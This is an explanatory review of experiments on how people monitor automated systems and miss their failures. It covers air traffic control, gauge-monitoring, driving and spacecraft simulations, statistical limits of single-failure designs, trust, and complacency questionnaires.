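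*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. Each student managed an airspace through three half-hour scenarios with ten conflicts in each. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether the two would come too close and then act.

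Both systems were 80% reliable and failed on the same six conflicts. This avoids the usual difficulty with rarity, because everyone had the same failures to catch at the same times. Students with the highlighting resolved the conflicts their system missed faster than students with the higher-degree system did. Practice may explain this, because the highlighted pairs included 18 near-misses as well as the real conflicts, so these students had to keep judging distances throughout the session. With either system, people resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual for them.

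Another experiment at the same university shows that a lower degree of automation can also make failures harder to detect. In the simulation, 192 people used highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and the automation failed only once. The researchers compared each of the other groups with the group that had only automatic resolution, where the failure was one unresolved conflict.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the conflict, compared with resolution alone |
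|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Highlighting that kept working helped people notice what the other system had missed, and notice it 23.6 seconds faster. When the highlighting failed, people seem to have assumed that an unmarked pair of aircraft was safe. The highlighting was supposed to narrow down where they had to look, so when it failed, the conflict was not among the places they checked.

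The result conflicts with a simple reading of the lumberjack effect, in which the lower-degree system should always be safer to lose. It also differs from the result of Griffiths and colleagues, whose students met six failures. By the later scenarios, those students had had several chances to learn that a conflict might appear without highlighting, while people who met only one failure had not. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and neither varied the number of failures, so that number may not explain the different results. For a designer who wants highlighting to act as a backup, it matters more whether both systems depend on the same data. If they do, one fault could disable both, and people were more likely to miss the conflict when both failed than if they had never had highlighting.

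## When the automation fails only once

Automation that is 87.5% reliable misses about 12% of malfunctions. In the 1993 gauge task, participants therefore had an automation failure to catch about every five minutes. No airline would keep an autopilot that failed so often, so a critic can object that the task doesn't resemble any real system. Its detection rates might reflect how people treat poor equipment, not how they treat good equipment.

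Researchers can answer this objection by letting the automation fail only once. A participant who has seen it work without a fault until then is in much the same position as an operator whose system has never failed. But each session yields only one detection or miss, so the experimenter needs many participants to estimate the detection rate reliably.

### One louder pulse in an hour

Vigilance researchers had already tested people with a single signal. Loeb and Binford (1970), in *Examination of some factors influencing performance on an auditory monitoring task*, had people listen to pulses of noise for an hour, and only one pulse was louder than the rest. The lowest signal rate in their 1968 experiment was 30 an hour. If the pulses came as often as in that experiment, 6 to 24 a minute, listeners had to pick out one pulse among 360 to 1,440.

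When a session contains only one signal, researchers have to measure the vigilance decrement by presenting the signal early in some sessions and late in others, then comparing how many people report it. They cannot watch one person's detection rate fall during the hour. Participants also cannot learn during the session how common signals are, so someone who has heard nothing unusual for 50 minutes may reasonably suspect that no signal is coming.

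### Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman applied the same design to automation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group did the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks of the MATB, with the gauge task automated. The second group only monitored the automated gauges. The third did a simple visual vigilance task.

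Each student did two 30-minute sessions with one failure in each. The failure came in the first ten minutes of one session and in the last ten minutes of the other. Molloy and Parasuraman compared detection in these sessions with detection in an earlier practice session in which the students monitored by hand.

| Group | Manual practice | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, automated gauges | 83% | 58% |
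| Automated gauges only | 100% | 88% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% |

Students with three tasks did 25 points worse with the automation than by hand, even though the automation failed only once per session. The poor monitoring found in 1993 therefore does not depend on repeated failures. Students who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, as in 1993.

The simple visual task produced the largest drop, although students had no other work to distract them. The task's monotony may explain this. The gauges had four constantly moving pointers, which gave people more to look at, and Adams had also found little decline when people watched complicated displays for hours.

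The practice figures are slightly inconsistent. The article's text gives the number of students who missed the malfunction in practice as "two (of 24)", but the table's detection rate of 83% in each group of 12 means that two students missed it in each group, or four in total. If only two students missed it, the combined detection rate in practice was 92%, and the drop in at least one group was larger than the table shows.

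Students with three tasks, and those with the simple visual task, were more likely to catch an early failure than a late one. Students with three tasks caught 14 of 24 failures, and more early than late, so they must have caught at least eight of the 12 early failures (67%) and at most six of the 12 late ones (50%). By the same reasoning, students with the simple task, who made ten detections, caught at least 50% of the early failures and at most 33% of the late ones. Students who watched only the gauges did equally well in both periods.

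The late failures came only 20 to 30 minutes into a session. A real shift lasts many times longer, although Teichner's summary of vigilance studies suggests that most of the decline would have happened by then.

### How little one failure per session can establish

These percentages come from only 24 observations in each test condition. The table gives the range of true detection rates reasonably consistent with each result (a 95% Wilson interval), assuming the observations were independent.

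| Condition | Detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, practice | 10 of 12 | 55% to 95% |
| Three tasks, test | 14 of 24 | 39% to 76% |
| Gauges only, practice | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| Gauges only, test | 21 of 24 | 69% to 96% |
| Simple task, test | 10 of 24 | 24% to 61% |

The true rate for students with three tasks could be well below half or as high as three quarters. The interval for that rate overlaps most of the interval for the simple task, so the experiment can't show which of the two was harder to monitor.

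The observations are paired, because each student contributed two. If a student who misses one failure tends to miss the other, the second observation adds less information than the first. If every student had done the same thing both times, the experiment would effectively have had only 12 observations, and the interval would widen to 32% to 81%. Pairing does help with comparing early and late failures, since each student serves as their own baseline. But with 12 students, an exact paired test gives a significant result only if at least six more of them catch the early failure than the late one. For the three-task group, that would mean a fall from ten detections to four. A decline of 10 or 20 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant.

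The obvious solution is to run much larger experiments. If each person gets one failure and the experiment compares separate groups, a researcher needs about 48 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a true difference between detection rates of 83% and 58%. Finding a difference between 58% and 48% would take nearly 400 in each. The air traffic control experiment with a single failure had 192 participants, enough to reveal big differences between types of automation but not small ones.

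A single failure per student also doesn't show what the 58% means for an individual. Seven of the 12 students might always notice a failure and the other five never, or each student might have a 58% chance of noticing each time. If the students did two sessions with one failure in each, the first possibility would mean that seven caught both failures and five caught neither. The second would mean that about four caught both, six caught one and two caught neither. An employer could screen out poor monitors only in the first case.

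### Higher reliability over three sessions

Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tried to make their experiments more realistic by using more reliable automation and having people work with it for longer. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two experiments in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As reliability increased, participants trusted the automation more and monitored the displays less well. Their monitoring was much worse at the levels of reliability that the researchers considered realistic.

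*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the article, reports that the second experiment tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Detection depended heavily on the type of display. People did worse on displays that took more thought to monitor, and they kept getting worse on these displays as they gained experience with the system.

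Bailey and Scerbo's result seems to contradict Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that students monitored complicated gauges better than a simple display. But those students had no other task, while Bailey and Scerbo's participants were also flying. A complicated display may hold a person's interest when monitoring it is the only task, but get less attention when there is another task.

For real operators, the decline in detection with experience matters more than the exact detection rates. Molloy and Parasuraman found that half an hour was enough to lower detection, and Bailey and Scerbo found that detection could keep falling from one session to the next. Three sessions cannot show whether detection would level off or keep falling over the thousands of hours an airline pilot spends with an autopilot. Neither experiment separates the effect of trust in the automation from the effect of how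 rarely it fails.

### A simulated car that did not brake

A driver may have only seconds to deal with a failure. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) had 20 people drive a simulated car both normally and on an automated highway. Cars on this highway travelled in platoons, lines in which the automation kept the gaps short. Participants either led the platoon or followed another car by one second or a quarter of a second, which is about 22 feet at 60 miles per hour.

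On one drive at the head of a platoon, another car moved in front of the participant's car and the automation failed to respond. Participants had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres behind the other car, but only half did. In a later lecture, *Automatisch rijden* ("automatic driving"), de Waard again reported that 50% made no response.

With 20 drivers, the 95% interval for the 50% share runs from 30% to 70%. The researchers staged the emergency only with the automation on, so the experiment does not show how many people would have braked when driving by hand. Most drivers probably brake by habit when a car cuts in, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the 50% was due to automation.

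A driver who did nothing may still have seen the problem. Participants rated the emergency drive as the riskiest, which suggests that many had noticed something was wrong, although they gave their ratings only afterwards. Some may have been waiting for the automation to brake, and others may not have known how to intervene or whether they were allowed to. The result therefore measures how many people took over, which may be lower than the number who detected the failure.

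De Waard and colleagues concluded that drivers should not have a passive role if designers expect them to take back control, and that the system should make its status and failures obvious. Their experiment supports the concern about passive drivers, but they did not test a more active role or a clearer warning. Their *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (1999) discusses the use of a simulator and whether drivers could take back control when something happened that the automation had not detected.

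### Is the first failure the worst?

Giving each person one failure makes sense if the first failure differs from later ones. Researchers who believe it does describe a first-failure effect, in which people handle a trusted system's first failure worse than later ones. Christopher Wickens and Xidong Xu made the related argument in 2002 that the first failure reduces people's trust in the automation and their reliance on it more than later failures do.

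Researchers cite several experiments as evidence for the first-failure effect, including those by Merlo and colleagues and by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. They also cite Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, but it mainly compared early and late failures within a session, and a late failure can still be the first.

The effect may depend on the type of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly received correct advice. They distinguished incorrect advice, which can lead to automation bias, from missing advice, which reveals who has stopped monitoring for themselves.

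*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, provides the clearest comparison of a first failure with a second. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. When a fault occurred, a red light came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could confirm the diagnosis at once or first check it by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communication signal.

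The researchers had trained the students for about four hours to diagnose seven faults without help, and admitted only those who passed a test. They told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. They then divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and two did not. In each pair, one group received five correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and the other received 20. This table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

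| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were about a quarter as likely to follow its wrong advice as students who had not. They also checked more thoroughly throughout. Those who then received 20 correct diagnoses looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no earlier failure.

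Only 11 students made the error, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers reported a significant difference, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. Students who had received more correct diagnoses beforehand were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong one. This differs from Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declines with experience, but 20 diagnoses in two hours may be too few to show a decline.

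Trust also fell more after the first failure than after the second. Students with no earlier failure trusted the aid increasingly until it failed, when their ratings dropped sharply to slightly below where they had started. In the group that saw a failure at the start, trust recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but did not catch up with the other group's, and it fell again after the second failure. Trust was already lower before the second failure and had less far to fall, so the smaller drop does not necessarily mean that people take a second failure less seriously.

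Earlier experiments give less consistent support for a first-failure effect. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar task, no student with an aid missed its first failure but a quarter missed the second, which is the opposite of a first-failure effect in detection. Response times did fit the effect, because the aid slowed students much more on the first failure than on the second. Everyone was more tired by the second failure, so fatigue may have hidden a first-failure effect on detection.

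In the 1993 gauge experiments, people with constant-reliability automation kept missing failures block after block, so the problem is not limited to the first failure. Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. In the spacecraft simulation, the red light stayed on after a wrong repair, so every student who accepted a bad diagnosis found out. In the gauge task, people never learned which failures they had missed, so those failures could not make them more careful.

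If this is right, the first failure an operator notices matters more than the first one that occurs, and single-failure experiments are a good model only of operators who have never seen their system fail.

### From the laboratory to one failure in two weeks

Even one failure in half an hour is frequent compared with real monitoring jobs. Craig, who studied how observers adjust their reports to the number of signals, estimated that people in those jobs may encounter a critical signal only about once every two weeks, or once in 80 hours for someone who watches for 40 hours a week. In 80 hours, a participant would hear 80 signals in Loeb and Binford's 1970 task, and would encounter 160 failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment and 960 in the 1993 gauge task with 87.5% reliable automation.

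The laboratory results can't be reliably extrapolated to 80 hours. People with constant-reliability automation in the 1993 task detected 33% of failures that came at least 12 times an hour, while Molloy and Parasuraman's students, also doing three tasks, detected 58% of failures that came twice an hour. A line through these two results would rise as failures became rarer and predict that operators would catch nearly everything, which almost all the other evidence on rarity contradicts. The two experiments differed in how long people had worked with the automation and how often it had failed, and with so few participants some of the gap may be chance.

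Signal detection theory gives another way to extrapolate to rarer failures. The table extends the earlier calculation for the gauge task. As before, the figures describe an observer who minimizes errors, not real people.

| Failures left to the person | Detected if d′ is 3 | Detected if d′ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 minutes | 46% | 79% |
| 1 in 30 minutes | 24% | 64% |
| 1 in an hour | 18% | 57% |
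| 1 in 80 hours | 1% | 18% |

The values in the last row depend heavily on how the observer weighs a miss against a false alarm, so they are not forecasts. If the observer considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, detection at one failure in 80 hours rises from 18% to 79% when d′ is 4. The observer would then raise about one false alarm an hour, which might be acceptable if checking a gauge takes a few seconds. To predict operators' detection rate, an experimenter would have to know how they weigh these errors, and cannot learn that from students who lose nothing by missing a failure.

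Laboratory studies also use signal probabilities far higher than those of real failures. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, which *The vigilance decrement* describes, the lowest signal probability was 2%. In the gauge calculation, one failure in 80 hours is one event in 115,200. No one has shown that detection depends on signal probability in the same way when signals are more than 2,000 times rarer.

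Laboratory detection rates may also be too high because participants can guess that a fault is likely, unlike an operator who has seen nothing wrong for a month. Short time limits may make them too low, since a real malfunction may last for minutes and produce several symptoms.

An operator who meets one failure every two weeks faces about 25 in a working year. At a detection rate of 58%, the operator would miss about 10 of them. Across the interval for Molloy and Parasuraman's result, the number missed would range from 6 to 15, even if nothing else differed between the laboratory and the job.

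Measuring the real rate directly would be slow. At one failure every 80 hours, 24 observations would take 1,920 hours of watching, or about a year's work for one operator. Molloy and Parasuraman collected 24 observations from 12 students in 12 hours. The operator's record would produce an interval about as wide as theirs, provided that someone else knew about every failure the operator missed.

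## Attention, trust and whether infrequent checking is an error

Detection rates don't measure where people were looking when the failures happened. The main explanation for complacency is that people with other work to do shift their gaze from the automated task to the manual ones. In the MATB, the tracking symbol soon drifts off center if the participant stops watching it. The automated gauges rarely need action, so a participant who ignores them sees nothing go wrong.

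### How often people look

Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and one brief look is enough to notice it. Someone who looks every 10 seconds catches every fault. Someone who looks every 30 seconds catches about a third, because two faults in three begin and end between looks. People don't look at perfectly regular intervals, so the last column of the table assumes that looks come at random moments, at the same average rate.

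| Average time between looks | Looks in 10 minutes | Faults caught, regular looks | Faults caught, random looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 100% | 63% |
| 15 seconds | 40 | 67% | 49% |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 17% | 15% |

These figures are illustrative and not fitted to any study. The constant-reliability group in the 1993 gauge experiment also caught 33% of failures, but its members may not have looked every 30 seconds. They could have scored the same by looking every 10 seconds and failing to notice two of every three faults they looked at. Researchers have to record eye movements to tell these possibilities apart.

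Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a plan to let pilots choose their own routes while controllers intervened only when necessary. A computer aid predicted conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close to each other. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid missed one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better when they worked without the aid.

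Eye-movement records showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. This fits the attention explanation, because they could have seen the conflict for themselves on that display. It does not prove that looking less caused the misses, since a tired or less skilled controller might both look less and detect less. The result is also imprecise because each controller faced only one such failure.

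Other experiments show that people look more when they have reason to. In a 2005 simulation of drone flying, an automatic monitor checked the aircraft's systems while participants did other demanding tasks. Participants looked at the gauges more when the monitor often missed faults, as Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance predicts. In another experiment, four groups had alarms that were 68.75% to 93.75% reliable and whose only errors were misses. All four did better than a group with no alarm, but the group with the least reliable alarm had to work harder to divide its attention and did worse on another task.

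People adjust less well when they supervise several systems at once. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, the least reliable of the three displays made errors six times as often as the most reliable one, but participants looked at all three about equally. They also detected roughly the same share of failures on each display. The researchers suggested that people at first trust such a system as a whole instead of judging each part separately.

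Incident reports suggest that attention matters outside the laboratory too. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the ASRS between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate reason. These reports depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and a pilot may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the autopilot too much.

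Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

### Looking without seeing

People can also look straight at a failure and not notice it. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and about half missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In 2006, Daniel Memmert recorded viewers' eye movements during the same video and found that those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, as long as those who noticed it.

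The same thing may have happened when Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display and people still missed failures. Similarly, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that experienced Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator often failed to notice when the automation changed modes. Sometimes the pilots looked at the label naming the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

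Manzey's group also found in the spacecraft simulation that some of the people who followed wrong advice had opened all the readings that contradicted it. They had checked as often and as fully as they should have, so counting their checks would not have identified them as complacent.

In the earlier illustration, the detection rate then depends on two things:

detection rate = share of faults looked at × share of those that the person notices

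A detection rate of 33% could mean that participants looked at a third of the faults and noticed all of those, or that they looked at every fault and noticed a third. More frequent checking would help more in the first case, and making faults easier to notice would help more in the second.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers one account of how this could develop. A connectionist model is a computer simulation of learning in which links between simple units grow stronger or weaker with experience. The simulated operator learns not to respond while the automation is handling a task, and the habit persists when the automation fails. This account does not depend on self-satisfaction or any judgment about the machine. But a simulation that reproduces people's results does not show that people learn the same way, since other mechanisms might produce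 the same pattern.

### Is a missed failure a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers could not infer complacency from missed failures. An operator with several displays has to divide time between them. The best division depends on how quickly each display changes, how often it shows a fault, how much harm a missed fault does and how much each look interferes with other work. Even an operator who divides time in the best way will miss faults that appear and disappear between looks.

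Comparing automated work with manual work does not solve this problem. Automation leaves people fewer failures to catch, so it may be right for them to look less often than they would when doing the task by hand. They would then miss a larger share of the failures without having done anything wrong.

Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers must work out the best rate of looking and then compare the operator's actual rate with it. An operator who looks less often than the optimum is complacent, one who looks more often is skeptical, and one who matches it is "eutactic", meaning well ordered. These definitions don't depend on the detection rate, so a skeptical operator could miss a failure by bad luck and a complacent one could catch it.

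Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behavior complacent is unfair to operators. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their warning that to do so is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the fault might lie in the system's design instead.

#### When a look is worth taking

The gauge task shows how the best rate could depend on the number of failures. Suppose again that each fault lasts 10 seconds, that one look is enough, and that the person looks no more than once every 10 seconds. A look is worth taking if

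chance that the look catches a fault × cost of a missed fault > cost of a look

The chance that a single look catches a fault is the share of time during which a fault is showing. With 12 failures an hour, faults show for a total of 120 of every 3,600 seconds, so on average one look in 30 catches a fault.

| Failures left to the person | Looks needed, on average, to catch one |
|---|---|
| 42 an hour (56.25% reliability) | 9 |
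| 12 an hour (87.5% reliability) | 30 |
| 1 an hour | 360 |
| 1 in 80 hours | 28,800 |

If a missed fault is 100 times as bad as the small disruption of a look, looking is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the last two. At one failure in 80 hours, a missed fault would have to be more than 28,800 times as bad as a look, which it might be in an aircraft or a nuclear plant. If the fault lasted five minutes instead of 10 seconds, catching it would take only 960 looks in the 80 hours, so infrequent checks make more sense for faults that develop slowly.

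In this calculation, the best strategy is to look either every 10 seconds or not at all, because it treats every look as equally harmful to tracking. In practice, an occasional glance hardly affects tracking, while constant glancing ruins it, so the best rate would usually fall somewhere in between. If that rate were one look every 20 seconds, an ideal operator would catch only half of the faults.

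Another standard for how often to check comes from signal engineering. An observer loses no information by sampling a reading at least twice per cycle of its fastest variation. A pointer that completes at most three cycles a minute would need six looks a minute. By this standard, the best rate depends on how fast the reading varies, not on how reliable the automation is.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate the best pattern of looking for a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model scored each pattern, so they could measure how far a participant's pattern was from the best one. According to the model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was.

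Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time. The researchers argued that this improvement did not fit complacency, because people growing complacent should have moved away from the best strategy.

The trend is evidence that complacency does not grow with experience, but it does not rule out complacency. If the extra cost came from looking less often than was optimal, participants were complacent by Moray and Inagaki's definition, even as they improved. The conclusion also depends on the costs the researchers assigned to misses and looks, which participants may have weighed differently.

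#### The reply

Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition also judges people against a standard of checking. But in their 2010 review they did not accept that researchers can say nothing without a complete model of the best behavior, which nobody has for most real systems. They pointed to tasks, such as the spacecraft simulation, in which the experimenter knows exactly which readings a person needs to verify the aid's advice. Anyone who accepts a diagnosis without opening those readings has checked too little, even if the diagnosis is correct.

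That standard, however, ignores the time and attention that checking takes. Someone who skips one reading out of ten to keep up with another duty may have made a sensible choice. Participants who skipped a reading broke the experimenters' instruction always to check, but that does not make skipping it a poor use of attention.

The 1993 gauge experiment provides a better answer to Moray and Inagaki, and it does not require calculating the optimum. The variable-reliability group caught far more failures without neglecting its other work, so the constant-reliability group was probably not using the best strategy.

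The constant-reliability group could be defended on the grounds that checking also takes effort, which the experimenters did not count, or that 24 people were too few to reveal a small loss in tracking. Participants also never learned of the failures they missed, so they may have checked at a sensible rate for the failures they knew about. In that case, the missing feedback is as much at fault as the participants.

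### Complacency as a "folk model"

Moray and Inagaki thought that complacency could exist but that researchers had not measured it properly. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the more basic objection that the concept itself explains nothing. They called it a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds scientific because experts use it.

They gave three reasons. The usual definitions of complacency replace one label with another, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking the behavior into measurable parts. The idea is also hard to refute, because an investigator who knows that a crew missed something can always call the crew complacent. And people stretch it to cover very different situations, from a bored radar operator to a busy pilot.

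The criticism applies well to accident reports. An investigator who writes that a crew flew into a mountain because they were complacent has mostly restated that the crew did not notice they were approaching it. Aerossurance similarly asks whether complacency is a convenient label for impatient investigators to use.

This criticism applies less well to the experiments. In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens answered similar criticism of situation awareness, workload and trust by arguing that such concepts have measurable definitions and lead to predictions that experiments can contradict. The same is true of complacency in the behavioral sense. Parasuraman's group predicted in 1993 that people would monitor automation less well when its reliability stayed constant, and the results could have contradicted this. Complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, so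 the idea does not fit every outcome.

The disagreement is partly about what "complacency" means. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized the idea of complacency as a state of mind that causes accidents, while the experimenters mostly use the word for a pattern of performance. The word can still mislead, because readers who see that a group "showed complacency" may assume that its members felt too sure of themselves, which can't be determined from a detection rate.

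### Does trust make people look less?

Trust is the most obvious possible psychological explanation for poor monitoring. If this explanation is correct, people who trust an automatic system more should look at it less. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it on a scale, then compare the ratings with failure detection or eye movements.

Some experiments have found that people monitor automation less when they trust it more. In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found this in people supervising a simulated industrial process. Distrust of one function also spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. In 2016, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tracked the gaze of 35 people doing another task in a simulated self-driving car. Those who trusted the car more checked on it less often.

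Bagheri and Jamieson also measured trust in their 2004 repeat of the 1993 experiment and found no clear relation between trust and monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, but only in the pooled data.

Pooling groups can produce a correlation between trust and detection that has little to do with trust. Suppose one group has poor automation, rates its trust at about 3 out of 7 and detects 70% of failures, while another has good automation, rates its trust at 6 and detects 40%. Even if trust predicted nothing within either group, the combined data would show that more trusting people detect a smaller share of failures. The cause could be that failures are rarer with good automation.

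Analyzing each group separately has the opposite problem. Everyone in a group has seen the automation perform the same way, so their trust ratings may differ too little to reveal a real effect of trust. A better test would change trust while keeping the automation and its failures identical. Bowden and colleagues came close by changing only what people expected of the automation, and detection changed as a result.

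The direction of cause is also uncertain. Trust may reduce checking, but people who check often will also notice more failures and may trust the system less as a result. Ratings collected at the end of a session cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People also use automation for reasons other than trust. Gawron describes experiments in which Victor Riley's participants could let an automatic system sort characters into letters and numbers while they kept a marker on target. About 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. The share did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

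A more recent US Army experiment found a similar gap between belief and behavior. People with a general tendency to trust automation also trusted the particular system more, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. A higher workload did make them follow it more. Trust may still affect the separate decision of how closely to watch a system after handing it a task.

Some researchers model the relation between trust and monitoring instead of only testing for a correlation. *Modeling the Interplay Between Human Trust and Monitoring* (2022) reports an online experiment in which people supervised a robot worker. The researchers used the participants' behavior to build models that estimate how likely a person is to monitor the robot at a given level of trust. A system could use these estimates to prompt a supervisor who has probably stopped watching. The estimates depend on an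 accurate measure of trust, and operators cannot stop every few minutes to fill in a questionnaire.

Eye-tracking researchers have also begun to study how people manage several tasks, apart from what they think of the machine. One experiment compared a stable mode of mental control, in which a person concentrates on one task and resists switching, with a more flexible one. When the automation was unreliable, people in the stable mode were better at taking over by hand but did worse on their second task. The mode and the automation's reliability independently affected eye movements. People who trust a system equally might therefore look at it differently because of how they handle competing tasks.

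### Are some people more prone to complacency?

If some people are consistently poor at monitoring automation, an employer could identify them in advance. In the early 1990s, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. People rate 20 statements on a five-point scale. One statement is that using cash machines instead of bank tellers saves time.

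According to Gawron, 139 undergraduates completed the first version of the questionnaire. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, identified factors for general attitudes to automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Another 175 students gave similar results. This shows that the pattern of answers is stable, but not that people with high scores miss more failures.

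The scale's developers found a correlation of −0.42 between complacency potential and detection on the gauge task among people with high scores. Within that group, complacency potential accounts for about 18% of the variation in detection. Because there was no relation among the other participants, a low score is little help in predicting how well someone will monitor.

In a 2001 NASA experiment, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates the complacency scale, along with questionnaires on proneness to boredom and on everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The students then completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart, in which they did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system for failures. When the researchers split the students at the middle score on the complacency scale, the high-scoring half did worse at both monitoring and tracking.

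The tracking result does not fit well with the idea that the scale measures complacency. Someone who relies too much on automation would presumably neglect the automated task and have more attention for the manual one. Students who did worse on both tasks may simply have been less able or less motivated.

Complacency scores also correlated strongly with scores on the other questionnaires, at 0.71 for everyday lapses and 0.60 for boredom, and lapses and boredom correlated at 0.72. Among students with the same score for everyday lapses, the correlation between complacency and boredom would drop to about 0.18. The complacency scale may therefore partly measure a general tendency to be absent-minded.

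In 2019, researchers published a newer questionnaire with separate questions about monitoring, partly because the older scale mostly covers attitudes. Only the monitoring questions correlated significantly with people's responses to hypothetical situations (again 0.42 in size). They also predicted these responses better than the other measures of personal differences could alone. But people were describing what they would do, and someone who expects to check a gauge every few seconds may not do so after an hour without a failure.

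## Experience, training and task design

Questionnaires are poor at identifying people who monitor automation well, so employers depend mostly on experience and training. In the laboratory, neither has helped as much as one might expect, given that a pilot knows what a failing engine looks like and a trainee can practice catching failures before any of them matter. The training that worked best improved detection only of the kind of failure that people had practiced.

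### Pilots and other skilled operators

Most participants in the gauge experiments had never flown an aircraft. In a study published in 1998, Indramani Singh and colleagues gave the task to nonpilots and to pilots with an average of about 440 flight hours. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review of this research by Singh, Singh and colleagues, reports that the pilots showed similar complacency.

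That is modest experience, since a pilot generally needs 1,500 hours to fly for a US airline. The gauges in the MATB also behave unlike real engine instruments, so knowing about engines may not help. In 2001, Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman gave general-aviation pilots a more realistic task, flying a simulator with an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system. This system monitors the engines in many airliners and displays a message when something is wrong. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with it than when they monitored the engines themselves.

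Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended a response.

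Expertise does affect how people respond once they see signs of a failure. In 2008, Schriver and colleagues found that expert pilots paid more attention to the cues that revealed a failure, and that pilots who did so made more accurate decisions. This skill is little help to people who have not looked at the instrument showing the failure.

These experiments show that skilled people detect fewer failures when automation takes over a task, but not that they do as badly as students. If a pilot's detection rate fell from 90% by hand to 65% with automation, and a student's fell from 70% to 45%, both would lose 25 percentage points, but the pilot would still catch far more malfunctions.

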